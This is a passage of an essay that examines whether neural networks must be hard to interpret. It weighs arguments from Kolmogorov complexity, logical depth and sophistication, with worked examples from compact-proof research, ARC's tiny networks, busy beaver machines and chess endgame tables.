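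Explanations can also be shorter if they only have to cover inputs close to one case. This is clearly true when the neighbourhood is so small that f hardly changes, since a single value is enough. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao claims that the explanation's length grows only with the logarithm of the radius, but the proof leaves out the bits needed to store a value for each small region.

The pessimistic argument needs an explanation's error to rise with the model's complexity. Rao has a theorem saying that it does, using practical measures of complexity such as the number of weights. The proof assumes that the smallest distance between outputs shrinks as models become more complex, but a few lines later it has the same quantity growing. The theorem can't be right as a general claim, because a network with a billion weights may have learned to answer "no" to everything, and a one-line explanation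 of that network would have no error.

Rao's information-theoretic bound has a different problem. It relies on the false claim that a function's output cannot carry more information about its input than the function's own description contains. A program that copies its input is a counterexample, because it is very short but its output contains everything in the input. Rao compares the claim to Chaitin's disputed view of what axioms can prove.

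### What regulators can ask for

Rao's regulatory theorem states that no framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. The proof considers a model whose Kolmogorov complexity exceeds what people can cope with. The complexity gap theorem implies that any interpretable explanation of this model has some error. Rao adds that this error is not negligible for sufficiently complex models, but that doesn't follow, because the bound on the error does not grow with complexity.

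The conclusion depends on three further assumptions. The first is that capable models have a K above the human limit, which is plausible, though Legg's theorem does not establish it for models with a fixed amount of memory. The second is that K is a good measure of what people can understand. The third is that regulators regard a single wrong output among 10^301 as unacceptable. If we grant all three, the theorem is true, but it only applies the complexity gap theorem to regulation.

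Rao suggests that Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act may contain a contradiction of this kind, because it requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output while remaining accurate. But helping someone interpret an output is a different task from supplying a simpler function that gives the same output in every case. Some of Rao's policy advice is sensible whether or not the theorem holds, such as the recommendations that regulators specify how much error they will accept and set different requirements for different purposes.

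### A theorem about learners

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) cites Rao's theorem as evidence of a trade-off, along with a result that sounds much stronger. Cheng writes that *Gödel Incompleteness Theorem for PAC Learnable Theory* (Ma, Wu and Han, 2024) showed that a sufficiently powerful learning algorithm is necessarily uninterpretable when applied to certain objects.

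In "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a learner given enough examples will very probably find a hypothesis with a small error. Ma and colleagues use the word "interpreter" for whatever turns raw information into something observable, and they equate the search for the best interpreter with PAC learning. Their theorem states that some objects are PAC-learnable even though the best interpreter is not among the available ones.

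This has little to do with whether people can understand a model. A straight line can approximate a gentle curve well without matching it exactly, and that does not make either one uninterpretable. Ma and colleagues conclude that strong enough learning algorithms cannot be interpretable, but that would follow only if "interpreter" meant a human-readable explanation. The theorem therefore does not support Cheng's claim.

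Cheng's own argument compares language models with expert systems, programs from the 1980s that applied IF-THEN rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. Cheng argues that if people could fully explain a language model, they could write down readable rules for everything it does. Those rules would amount to an expert system, but expert systems turned out to be much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules can exist.

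However, the failure of expert systems shows only that the rules people wrote were weaker than neural networks. At most, it suggests that far more rules would be needed. A neural network is already a finite list of arithmetic instructions, so a complete set of rules exists, and the open question is whether anyone could understand it. Cheng also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model can't fully explain itself. But the theorem limits what a formal system can prove, and it doesn't prevent a program from printing a complete copy of its own text.

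### Epistemic complexity

Scorzato's *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* offers a more careful proposal from philosophy. It identifies a model's interpretability with the inverse of its *epistemic complexity*, which is roughly the length of the shortest statement that gives all the model's assumptions and connects them to things people can measure.

Without this condition, we could make any model look simple by inventing the right vocabulary. For a network that distinguishes pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, we could define a picture's "p-dogness" as the network's final output. The whole model would then be "answer 'dog' if p-dogness is above one half". Scorzato argues that p-dogness is not measurable, because changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice can move it from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

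On this account, understanding a model means knowing its assumptions and doesn't require following every step from input to output. Physicists cannot reproduce a simulation's millions of operations by hand, but a few equations determine the result. Neural networks are harder to understand because nobody knows which details matter. The outcome may depend on the starting weights or on particular training examples, so the list of assumptions has to include them all. The list would be much shorter if researchers found simple rules that guaranteed the same behaviour regardless of these details. Scorzato warns that this may be impossible, since a network's flexibility may be inseparable from its sensitivity to detail.

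Scorzato is mainly interested in whether we can estimate how reliable a model is, and the length of the model's assumptions is plausibly relevant to that. Length is less useful for measuring how easily people can navigate a model. One of the traditional scientific models in the paper is the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. It gets longer with every disease that doctors add, but a new page about a rare tropical infection doesn't make the page about measles harder to read.

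Kolmogorov complexity has the same weakness, as Wikipedia illustrates, and the complexity gap theorem does not remove it. Suppose a telephone directory lists random seven-digit numbers for a million people, at about 23 bits each. Any explanation much shorter than 23 million bits will get someone's number wrong. Yet if the names are in alphabetical order, a reader can find any number in about twenty steps by repeatedly halving the names left to search.

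### Explanations as shorter proofs

It is harder to tell whether a low K makes a model easy to understand, because people can easily think they understand a network when they don't. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a strict test that measures how much an explanation shortens a proof that the network works.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so we can prove how accurate a network is by running it on all of them. A good explanation of how a network works should allow a shorter proof by showing which cases we can skip.

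The explanation was that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The researchers turned this explanation into 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy. Whenever they did not know how part of a network behaved, they assumed the worst case.

| Basis of the proof | Arithmetic operations | Quantities left unexplained | Accuracy guaranteed |
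|---|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 2^47 | 2^30 | 99.92% |
| Mainly the network's layout | 2^25 | 2^14 | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | 2^21 | 2^13 | 70.2% |

The layout alone made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The full explanation made the proof another sixteen times shorter but made the guarantee much weaker. Without one technical refinement, the guarantee fell to 34.9%, and some other variants guaranteed almost nothing. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

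Much of the difficulty came from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. In the matrix that determines attention, the pattern they had explained was about 620 times stronger than the next one, and the remaining patterns hardly affected the results. But this matrix is the product of several others. When the researchers replaced each of those with its main pattern, they had to assume that the leftover errors would combine in the most damaging way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They could get a tighter bound only by multiplying out the matrices, the work they had hoped to avoid. They speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up.

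This is better evidence for pessimism than any of Rao's theorems, because it identifies something in trained networks that makes explanations long. But K does not reveal it. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of operations needed to carry it out, and "run the network on every input" takes by far the most operations even though it is the shortest proof to write down. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends their method for grading any explanation of a network's mechanism, using the guarantee to measure accuracy and the proof's length to measure simplicity.

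### Tiny networks that nobody fully understands

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has since worked on such estimates. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

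ARC's practical test is whether someone can estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights at least as precisely as by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. A stricter test, for full understanding, counts the bits of coincidence that remain after the explanation, including any that the explanation itself relies on. This total should not exceed the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

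The researchers fully understand a network with ten parameters that handles lists of two numbers and makes about one error in 13,000. Its output follows a simple formula in each of six regions, and they checked the regions one by one. Their explanation takes about 40 bits, 22 of which describe a near-equality between pairs of coefficients in two of the regions. They think they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters, which handles lists of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy.

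The researchers have not managed this for a 432-parameter network that handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what five of its sixteen internal units do. Some track the largest number so far, while others track the largest number excluding one particular entry. If the excluded entry is the largest in the list, the largest remaining number is the second-largest, and the researchers used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other eleven units are densely connected, and the researchers could not match most of its units to those in their own design. They also had no way to deal with the errors in their approximations.

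At 32 bits each, the 432 parameters take up 13,824 bits, less than a page of text. The network's K is therefore at most about 14,000 bits plus the length of the short program that runs it. An enciphered model can also be unreadable despite a low K, but nobody tried to hide anything in this network. ARC's failure doesn't prove that the network is impossible to understand, and ARC's tests are much stricter than checking whether a reader can find useful information. Still, in an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) described models of this kind as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

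An explanation of why a network works can be longer than the network itself. Checking every region is feasible for a network with ten parameters, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of computational steps. For much deeper networks, a region-by-region explanation would contain far more bits than the weights.

Some networks with a far higher K are easier to analyse, judged by ARC's practical test. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies simple layered networks with random weights. If the weights are truly random, K is almost certainly close to the maximum for networks of that size. Yet calculating how the weights transform the distribution of inputs gives better estimates than sampling. Random weights are easier to analyse because their effects average out predictably, whereas training can produce delicate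 arrangements of weights whose effects don't.

The paper conjectures that, given a record of how training selected a network's weights, reasoning from the network's mechanism can always produce estimates at least as good as those from any other method. If that is right, we could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, and the difficulty with the 432-parameter network would come from a lack of good methods.

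### The minimum length of a complete account

K sets a minimum length for any account of a model that is both exact and complete. If a reader can work out all of the model's outputs from an account, the account and the reader's method together form a program for the model's function f. The account must therefore contain at least K(f) bits, minus whatever the reader already knows. This applies to accounts in any language or format, including diagrams and software.

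We can sometimes estimate this minimum from the information a model can reproduce. A model that correctly gives the million random telephone numbers must have a K of about 23 million bits or more. Nobody knows K for a typical language model, but suppose it is a billion bits. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so a complete account in English would have about a billion characters, or 170 million words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take more than 11,000 hours. A team of sixty could read it in about five weeks, and someone with a single question might need only one page. K does not measure how the account is organised, which determines whether that page exists and whether anyone could find it.

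## Logical depth: how long a short description takes to run

A short description of a model is of little use to someone who would need a thousand years to work out its consequences. Kolmogorov complexity does not capture this problem because it measures only a program's length, not its running time. In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure that takes both into account. This measure, *logical depth*, is roughly the time it takes to produce an object from a description with nothing superfluous in it. Bennett wanted to distinguish objects with a long history, such as a human body, from objects that are too orderly or too random to need one, such as a crystal or a gas.

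### The definition

Bennett considered the programs that print an object x and that nobody could compress by more than c bits. In symbols, K(p) ≥ |p| − c, where |p| is the length of the program p. The depth of x at significance level c is the running time of the fastest of these programs. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use a simpler variant, which they argue is close enough to the original:

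depth_c(x) = the running time of the fastest program that prints x and has at most K(x) + c bits.

Without a limit on program length, every object would be shallow, because a program that contains the whole object can print it quickly. For the first million digits of pi, such a program needs about 3.3 million bits, while a program that calculates them needs only a few thousand. Using the longer program to explain the digits would mean treating their agreement with pi as a coincidence with a probability of about 2^−3,300,000.

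The definition includes the allowance of c bits because the shortest program can have an atypical running time. Suppose the shortest program for a file has 1,000 bits and runs for a million years, while another has 1,003 bits and finishes in a second. It would be odd to call the file deep because of three bits. A different universal machine might also make the second program the shorter one, and without the allowance the file's depth would then fall from a million years to a second. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains that the allowance makes depth stable under small changes to the object or the machine. The allowance also makes it possible to prove the slow growth law, the main theorem about depth.

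An object's depth therefore depends on the significance level c. The depth never increases as c rises, and once c is large enough to allow the program that contains the whole object, the depth falls to the time needed to copy the object out.

### Four objects

The million-symbol string that repeats 01 has a program of 160 bits that finishes almost immediately, so it is shallow.

A record of a million coin flips is also shallow, for a different reason. Almost no such record can be produced by a program more than twenty bits shorter than the record itself. A program that contains the flips and copies them out is therefore almost always close to the shortest, and it runs quickly.

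Bennett gives the digits of pi as an example of an object with a non-trivial history. A program of about 4,000 bits can calculate the first million digits, so it is at most about 4,000 bits longer than the shortest program that does so. A laptop can run it in a few seconds. At a significance level of 4,000 bits, the depth of the digits is therefore at most a few seconds, which is more than that of the repeated pattern but still very little. Antunes and colleagues count all strings that a program can compute efficiently as not deep.

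One very deep object is a table with one bit for each of the 2^n − 1 programs shorter than n bits, where the bit is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it does not. With n = 40, this table fills about 137 gigabytes. Yet its K is only about n bits plus a constant, because we can reconstruct the table from the number of programs that halt. We run all the programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and then we know that the others never will. Legg's three-step predictor uses its stored count in the same way.

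The reconstruction can't finish until the slowest halting program does. The longest time that any halting program of a given length can run is the *busy beaver function*, which grows faster than any function a program can compute. No other reconstruction program of about the same length can avoid this wait. The proof relies on flipping guesses, as Legg's proof about predictors did.

Suppose that, for every n, some program of at most n + c bits could print the table within a computable time limit, such as 2^(2^n) steps. Running every program of up to that length for that long would then give fewer than 2^(n+c+1) candidate tables, one of which would be correct. We can write a program that checks whether each candidate lists it as halting, then does the opposite of what the majority predict, so at least half of the candidates are wrong about it. A second program does the same with the remaining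 candidates, and so on. After n + c + 1 of these programs, no candidate is left, which contradicts the assumption that one was correct. The programs are short enough to appear in the table once n is large, since each needs only some fixed code and a few small numbers. The table's depth therefore outgrows every computable time limit.

### Chaitin's number Omega

Chaitin defined a number, Omega, that contains the same information as the halting table in a much smaller space. It is the probability that a program written by flipping coins will halt, so each halting program of length L contributes 2^−L to it. (This requires a code in which no program is the beginning of another.)

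The first n bits of Omega are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. We run all programs in parallel and add 2^−L to a running total whenever a program of length L halts. Once the total reaches the number formed by those n bits, no other program of up to n bits can halt, because it would add at least 2^−n and push the total above Omega.

No program much shorter than n bits can print the first n bits of Omega, so a program that simply contains them is nearly the shortest, which makes them shallow. The table holds practically the same information but is extremely deep, because it stores the results of a computation that Omega leaves to be done. This makes the table easier to use despite its depth. A person can find out whether a program halts by looking at one entry, instead of waiting longer than any computable limit to work it out from Omega.

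A predictor that satisfies Legg's theorem must have a high K, but it need not be deep. Legg's three-step predictor is barely longer than the theorem's lower bound, so a program that simply contains the predictor's text is nearly the shortest that can produce it. That program prints the text quickly, so the text is shallow. A pessimist who switches from K to depth therefore needs a new lower bound. The time the predictor takes to run is a separate question, because depth measures how long a short program takes to produce the predictor.

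### The slow growth law

Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. This is the slow growth law. Depth therefore has to come from a long computation, either in the process itself or in the history of its inputs.

If x has a short, fast program and a fast process turns x into y, then running one after the other makes y quickly. But y may be much simpler than x, and then the combined program is far too long to count as a short description of y. The proof has to show that y cannot be deep in this case either.

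This is easiest to follow with a version of depth based on probability, closely related to Bennett's. We again write programs by flipping coins, and call an object deep if fast programs account for only a tiny share of the probability of producing it. Suppose the total probability of producing a deep object y is 2^−200, so its shortest program has about 200 bits, but the probability that a fast program produces it is only 2^−300.

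Any fast program for x has some length, say 1,000 bits. The coins produce this program with probability 2^−1000, and it also leads quickly to y because the process from x to y is fast. At most 2^700 fast programs of this length can lead to y, because otherwise their combined probability would exceed 2^−300. We can therefore describe x in fewer bits by using the slow 200-bit program to make y, listing the fast 1,000-bit programs that lead to y, and giving the position of x's program on that list, which takes 700 bits. The total is 900 bits, plus a little for describing the process and the time limit.

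Any fast program for x, whatever its length, can be shortened by about 100 bits in the same way. This means that x was already deep, so if x is shallow, y must be shallow too.

*Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a more direct proof for infinite sequences. It also uses the law to show that the complement of the halting table, in which a 1 marks a program that never halts, is deep. Flipping every entry quickly turns either table into the other, so if one is deep, both are.

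### What training can add

Training turns data, code and random numbers into weights, and the law limits how much depth this process can add. If the weights are much deeper than the training run was long, the data must already have been deep, barring extraordinary luck in the random numbers.

OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations to train GPT-3, which would take a computer performing a trillion operations a second about 10,000 years. That is negligible compared with the computation required for the halting table, or for the extremely slow sequences that force Legg's predictors to be complex, so training cannot give a network anywhere near that much depth.

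The data may contribute more depth. Genomes come from billions of years of evolution, and games between chess engines come from a great many searches. A network trained on such data can acquire depth that its own training run was too short to create, though nobody knows how much of that depth survives in the weights.

The law sets only an upper limit, and the depth of the weights may have little to do with what the network has learned. For the network of GPT-3's size trained on nothing but 010101, the obvious short description of the weights is a program that repeats the whole training run. Unless another short program can produce the same weights faster, they are as deep as the run was long. But the function they compute might be "write the symbol that did not come last", which has very little depth.

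### No shortcut to understanding

Of the measures so far, depth comes closest to the intuition behind the pessimistic argument. People who call a network incomprehensible usually mean that no brief account would let anyone see why it does what it does, not that it contains many unrelated facts, like a telephone directory. K is higher for coin flips than for almost anything else, although there is nothing in them to understand. Depth is low for both coin flips and simple patterns, and high only for objects whose short descriptions all take a long time to run.

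Anyone who starts from a short theory of a deep object has to carry out a long computation to get to the details. This is true however intelligent they are, because the definition of depth covers every program. The only way to get there faster is to start from a longer description.

It is much harder to show that a particular object is deep. A short program that takes a long time to produce an object doesn't prove that the object is deep, because another program of similar length might produce it faster. Very small Turing machines illustrate this. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a rule for each combination of state and symbol specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. A five-state machine with two symbols has ten rules, which fit in fewer than fifty bits.

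The slowest five-state machine that halts when started on a blank tape takes 47,176,870 steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found it in 1989, but no one proved until 2024 that no other such machine takes longer. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) describe the proof in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. It determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and they checked it with the proof assistant Coq. This maximum number of steps, called a busy beaver value, was the first new one to be established in over forty years.

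A person can predict the machine's result with pencil and paper, without waiting for it to finish. At certain moments the tape is blank except for a single block of n ones, and how n changes from one such moment to the next depends on its remainder when divided by 3.

| Current block | Next block |
|---|---|
| n = 3k | 5k + 6 |
| n = 3k + 1 | 5k + 9 |
| n = 3k + 2 | none: the machine halts |

When the tape starts empty, n goes from 0 to 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on. After fourteen applications of the rule it reaches 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the machine halts. The final tape consists almost entirely of 001 repeated 4,095 times, so it is shallow even though the machine took 47 million steps to write it.

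BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page kept by people who study these machines, lists a six-state machine that halts only after more steps than a tower of powers, 10^10^10…, with ten trillion tens in it. No computer could run it to the end, so the proof that it halts must also rely on a shortcut.

Another six-state machine, Antihydra, has a simple rule, but nobody has found a shortcut that settles whether it halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives an equivalent procedure, which starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. Each step adds 2 to the counter if the number is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd, then increases the number by half its value, rounded down. The machine halts if the counter ever reaches −1.

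The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. After 2^38 rounds, or about 275 billion, the counter stood above 137 billion. If odd and even numbers came up like coin flips, the chance of the counter ever falling to −1 from there would be less than 10^(−28 billion). Almost everyone who has looked at the problem expects Antihydra to run forever, but nobody has proved that its odd and even numbers behave like coin flips.

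*Why busy beaver hunters fear the Antihydra* compares the problem to the Collatz conjecture, which states that if we start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, we always reach 1. AI solved many famous open problems in 2026, but by late in the year it had not solved either of these. In November, BusyBeaverWiki still listed the sixth busy beaver value as unsolved, and finding it requires settling Antihydra. A September 2026 manuscript on ProofAtlas, a site for mathematics by AI agents, proves that a positive fraction of whole numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, but the full Collatz conjecture remains open.

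Antihydra fits into a few lines of Python that a schoolchild could follow, so its difficulty doesn't come from being unreadable. Some larger machines are also easy to describe. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts about mathematics on Mastodon, drew attention to a 230-state machine that halts if and only if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that this can't be proved from those axioms. In November, theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed news that a contributor had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that does the same for another set theory, New Foundations. One sentence can explain what it would mean for either machine to halt, but ordinary mathematics may never settle whether it does.

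These machines give some reason for pessimism. A team could know every rule an AI system follows and still be unable to say whether it will ever do a particular thing. But that limit applies to programs of a few hundred bits, including ones nobody would call powerful, so it does not show that models become less interpretable as they become more capable.

### Paying for depth once

Logical depth measures how long it takes to compute an object from a short description of it. Once someone has run the computation and stored the result, nobody has to repeat it, and a long program that runs quickly can replace a short one that runs slowly.

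A chess endgame table has a short description that takes a long time to run. The table lists the outcome, with best play on both sides, of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, counting the kings. A program builds it backwards, starting from every checkmate position. It marks the positions from which a player can force checkmate in one move, then those from which a player can force it in two, and continues until no more positions change. The program is well under a megabyte, so the K of the whole table is too, but the computation grows enormously with each extra piece.

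In the compact Syzygy format, which Ronald de Man designed, the tables take up the following amounts of space.

| Pieces on the board | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Up to five | 1 gigabyte |
| Six | 150 gigabytes |
| Seven | 17 terabytes |

The seven-piece tables cover roughly 424 trillion positions and use about a third of a bit for each. An earlier set, produced on a supercomputer in Moscow in 2012, took up 140 terabytes because it stored the exact number of moves to checkmate.

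Storing a table doesn't change its logical depth, because depth is a property of the string. As far as anyone knows, every program of less than a megabyte that prints the seven-piece tables takes a very long time to run. The depth of the table sets a lower limit on the time someone with only the short program needs to produce the whole table. That limit doesn't apply to looking up an answer in the stored table, so a player who has it can find out whether a position is a win in a fraction of a second.

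The same applies to a trained network. Researchers already have the weights, so they don't need to regenerate them from a short description. Training already did the computation behind whatever depth the weights contain. Interpreting the network may still take a lot of work, but the slow growth law sets no minimum for that work, however much computation training took.

Endgame tables also give pessimists some support, because a player can look up the right move without understanding why it works. In the ending of king, rook and knight against king and two knights, the stronger side sometimes needs 262 moves to force checkmate. The table provides a correct move each time but no plan, and the chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than a beginner. Anyone who asks why the position is won gets only a longer list of moves, so the table is hardly navigable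 for that kind of question.

A proof can have the same defect. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and that several independent checks have confirmed it. Alpöge's attempt to write it out for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". In the same month, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that a human proof was emerging. The first proof's unreadability was therefore poor evidence that the theorem had no readable proof.

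Being slow to generate and being hard to read are different properties, as the slow growth law helps to prove. Suppose we encipher the text of Wikipedia with a short key. Enciphering and deciphering with the key are both fast, so by the law neither version can be much deeper than the other. Yet without the key, people can read only the original.

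## Sophistication: the length of the structured part

Logical depth ignores noise, but it measures time, and a pessimist might prefer to measure how much structure an object contains. Kolmogorov complexity (K) can't do this because, according to *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026), it "entangles" meaningful structure with irreducible randomness. This is why a directory of random telephone numbers can have a higher K than a physics textbook. *Sophistication* is an attempt to separate the two by measuring only the length of the part of a short description that captures an object's regularities, leaving out the bits that distinguish the object from others with the same regularities. If capable models had to be sophisticated, the telephone directory would no longer be a counterexample to the pessimistic argument, because nearly all of its bits are noise.

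### Dividing a description in two

Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, gives the example of a long series of astronomical observations. One part of a short description states the law of gravity and the settings of the observations, and the other part lists the measurement errors. A *two-part description* does the same for any string x. It consists of a model, which specifies a set S of strings that share x's regularities, and an index, which gives x's position in an ordered list of that set. The total length is

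K(S) + log₂|S|,

where K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists all the members of S and stops, and |S| is the number of members.

Suppose a coin lands heads one time in ten, and a million flips give exactly 100,000 heads. We can describe the record by stating the number of flips and the number of heads, which takes a few dozen bits, and then giving the sequence's index in a list of all sequences with those counts. There are about 2^469,000 such sequences, so the index takes about 469,000 bits. By the same counting argument as for a fair coin, hardly any of these sequences have a much shorter description, so K is almost certainly about 469,000 bits.

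Other models are possible. The following figures leave out the small amount of fixed code that each one needs.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any million flips | 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,020 |
| Any million flips with 100,000 heads | 40 | 469,000 | 469,000 |
| The same, with the first 100,000 flips written out | 47,000 | 422,000 | 469,000 |
| This sequence only | 469,000 | 0 | 469,000 |

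The model that allows any million flips doesn't include the rarity of heads, which wastes 531,000 bits. The models that contain some or all of the actual flips waste no bits, but they include noise in the structured part. The only structure is the number of heads. Even a small refinement adds more bits than it saves. Adding the number of heads in the first half of the record takes up to 17 bits and typically shortens the index by only nine.

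Andrei Kolmogorov described this trade-off in a talk in Moscow in 1974, as Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023) recount in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* His *structure function* gives the size of the smallest set that contains x and has a description of at most k bits:

Φₓ(k) = the minimum of log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k.

For the coin record, this function starts at a million, drops to 469,000 once k reaches a few dozen bits, and then falls by about one bit for every bit we add to the model. It can always fall at least that fast, because we can split any set in half and use one bit to say which half contains x. A steeper drop shows that the model has captured some structure. Here, about twenty extra bits in the model shorten the index by 531,000 bits.

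Kolmogorov said that an object without a short description is random only in a "negative sense". For it to be random in a positive sense, its curve must also reach the final one-for-one slope at a fairly small k, as the coin record's does. Sophistication is roughly the value of k at which that slope begins.

### Koppel's definition

Moshe Koppel introduced the word "sophistication" in 1987, using programs rather than sets as models. A description of a string x consists of a program p and some data d, and running p on d produces x. Given other data, p produces other strings that share x's structure. In *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, Koppel interpreted the length of p as the amount of planning that went into x. In a later text that Semenov and colleagues quote, he also described it as the least intelligence we must attribute to an unknown source broadcasting x.

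Koppel's definition was for infinite strings, and Koppel and Atlan developed it further in 1991. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) explains their idea by looking at how the description of the first N symbols grows. In simple cases its length is a constant plus hN, where h is the number of random bits per symbol (0.469 for the biased coin). The constant is the sophistication. The same work notes as a weakness that even in rather simple situations the "constant" can grow in proportion to log N, making the sophistication infinite.

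Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow later simplified the definition for finite strings. Their version, which appears in Antunes's *Useful Information* (2002), is

soph_c(x) = the length of the shortest program p that halts on every input and produces x from some data d, with |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c.

As with depth, the significance level c is the number of bits by which a description may exceed the shortest. For the biased coin, p contains the number of heads and turns an index into a sequence. For a fair coin, p only has to copy its data, so the sophistication is close to zero. The sophistication of any string x is at most K(x) plus a constant, because p can be the shortest program for x with an added instruction to ignore the data.

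### Why the model must halt on every input

If p did not have to halt on every input, no string would have any appreciable sophistication. Vitányi proves this by using an interpreter for a universal programming language as the model and the shortest program for x as the data. The interpreter has a fixed length, and the two parts together are barely longer than K(x). This is like treating Python as the structure of every Python program and the actual code as noise. The definition excludes the interpreter because it runs forever on some inputs, and the halting problem rules out adding a check that rejects exactly those inputs.

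Models that are sets need a similar rule. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, stress that the program for a set must list all its members and then stop. If it could keep listing members without ever indicating that the list was complete, "all strings with a K of at most k" would be a good model for every string whose K is k. A very short program can list these strings as it finds them, and a string's index in the list takes about k bits.

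The halting requirement still leaves a large loophole. An interpreter that stops after 2^1000 steps halts on every input and is only slightly longer than an ordinary interpreter. If one of the nearly shortest programs for x finishes within that limit, this interpreter can be the model and the program can be the data. The sophistication of x is then at most the interpreter's length. The program might contain ten million lines of intricate rules, and all of them would count as noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly argues that many complex objects lose their complexity because sophistication allows models unlimited computing time.

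### The sophistication of Legg's predictor

Legg's three-step predictor learns every sequence with a K of up to n bits. Its text is a short template plus one number, h, which counts the programs of length n or less that print symbols forever. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this text's sophistication, but one follows from Legg's results.

Suppose n is a million and the template takes 5,000 bits. Consider the set of all texts that combine this template with a 1,000,001-bit number. We can describe the set by giving the template and n, which takes a little over 5,000 bits. Picking out the text with the right h takes another 1,000,001 bits. By Legg's lower bound, no description of the text can be much shorter than a million bits, so this two-part description is only about 5,000 bits longer than the shortest.

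So at a significance level slightly above 5,000 bits, the text's sophistication is also not much more than 5,000 bits. If we increase n to a billion, K rises to about a billion, but the sophistication hardly changes. The text is a typical member of the set "this template plus any number of that length", and the digits of h count as noise, like the coin flips.

A high lower bound on K therefore doesn't imply a high lower bound on sophistication, at least for the texts of programs. Legg's predictor shows that a predictor can be this general without having a highly sophisticated text.

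This argument does not apply to the table of the predictor's guesses for every string up to some length. To produce such tables in the same way, a model would have to run the template with whatever number it received as data. If the number were too high, the predictor would wait forever, so the model would not halt on every input. The predictor's text is related to this table much as Chaitin's Omega is related to the halting table. Omega's digits are incompressible, so they count as noise, but Antunes and colleagues use the halting table as their example of a string with very complicated structure. A version of Legg's theorem might therefore hold for the table of guesses.

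No one seems to have published a version of the theorem for sophistication. Legg extended the theorem only to measures that account for computing time, memory or other resources. It isn't obvious what a version for sophistication should require of a predictor. It can't require the predictor to learn every sequence of low sophistication, because those include endless fair coin flips, which no predictor can learn.

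*Learning to Predict Non-Deterministically Generated Strings* (Koppel, 1991) avoided this problem by letting the predictor output "coin" as well as 0 or 1. In the sequences Koppel considered, a rule determines some bits and coin flips determine the rest. As in Legg's definition, the predictor must be right from some point on. For any computable time limit, Koppel described an algorithm that learns, with probability 1, any such rule that runs within the limit. It searches for the shortest combinations of a program and data that reproduce the sequence so far.

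In one of Koppel's examples, the rule sets every fourth bit to 1 and the others at random, but the sequence happens to begin with fifty 1s. Koppel gave the algorithm five candidate programs with made-up lengths, and its hypothesis changed three times.

| Bits read | Hypothesis | Length of program |
|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | Coin flips only | 1 |
| 14–50 | All 1s | 8 |
| 51–171 | Fifty 1s, then coin flips | 20 |
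| 172 onwards | Forty-eight 1s, then the true rule | 25 |

The algorithm adopts a longer program only when that program reduces the data enough to make up for its extra length. The program it settles on treats the lucky start as part of the rule, so it differs from the one that generated the sequence, but from then on it gives the same predictions. If the time limit has a short definition, the algorithm is short, however long the rules it learns. Koppel's result therefore gives no reason to think that general predictors must be sophisticated.

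### What a high score would mean for a reader

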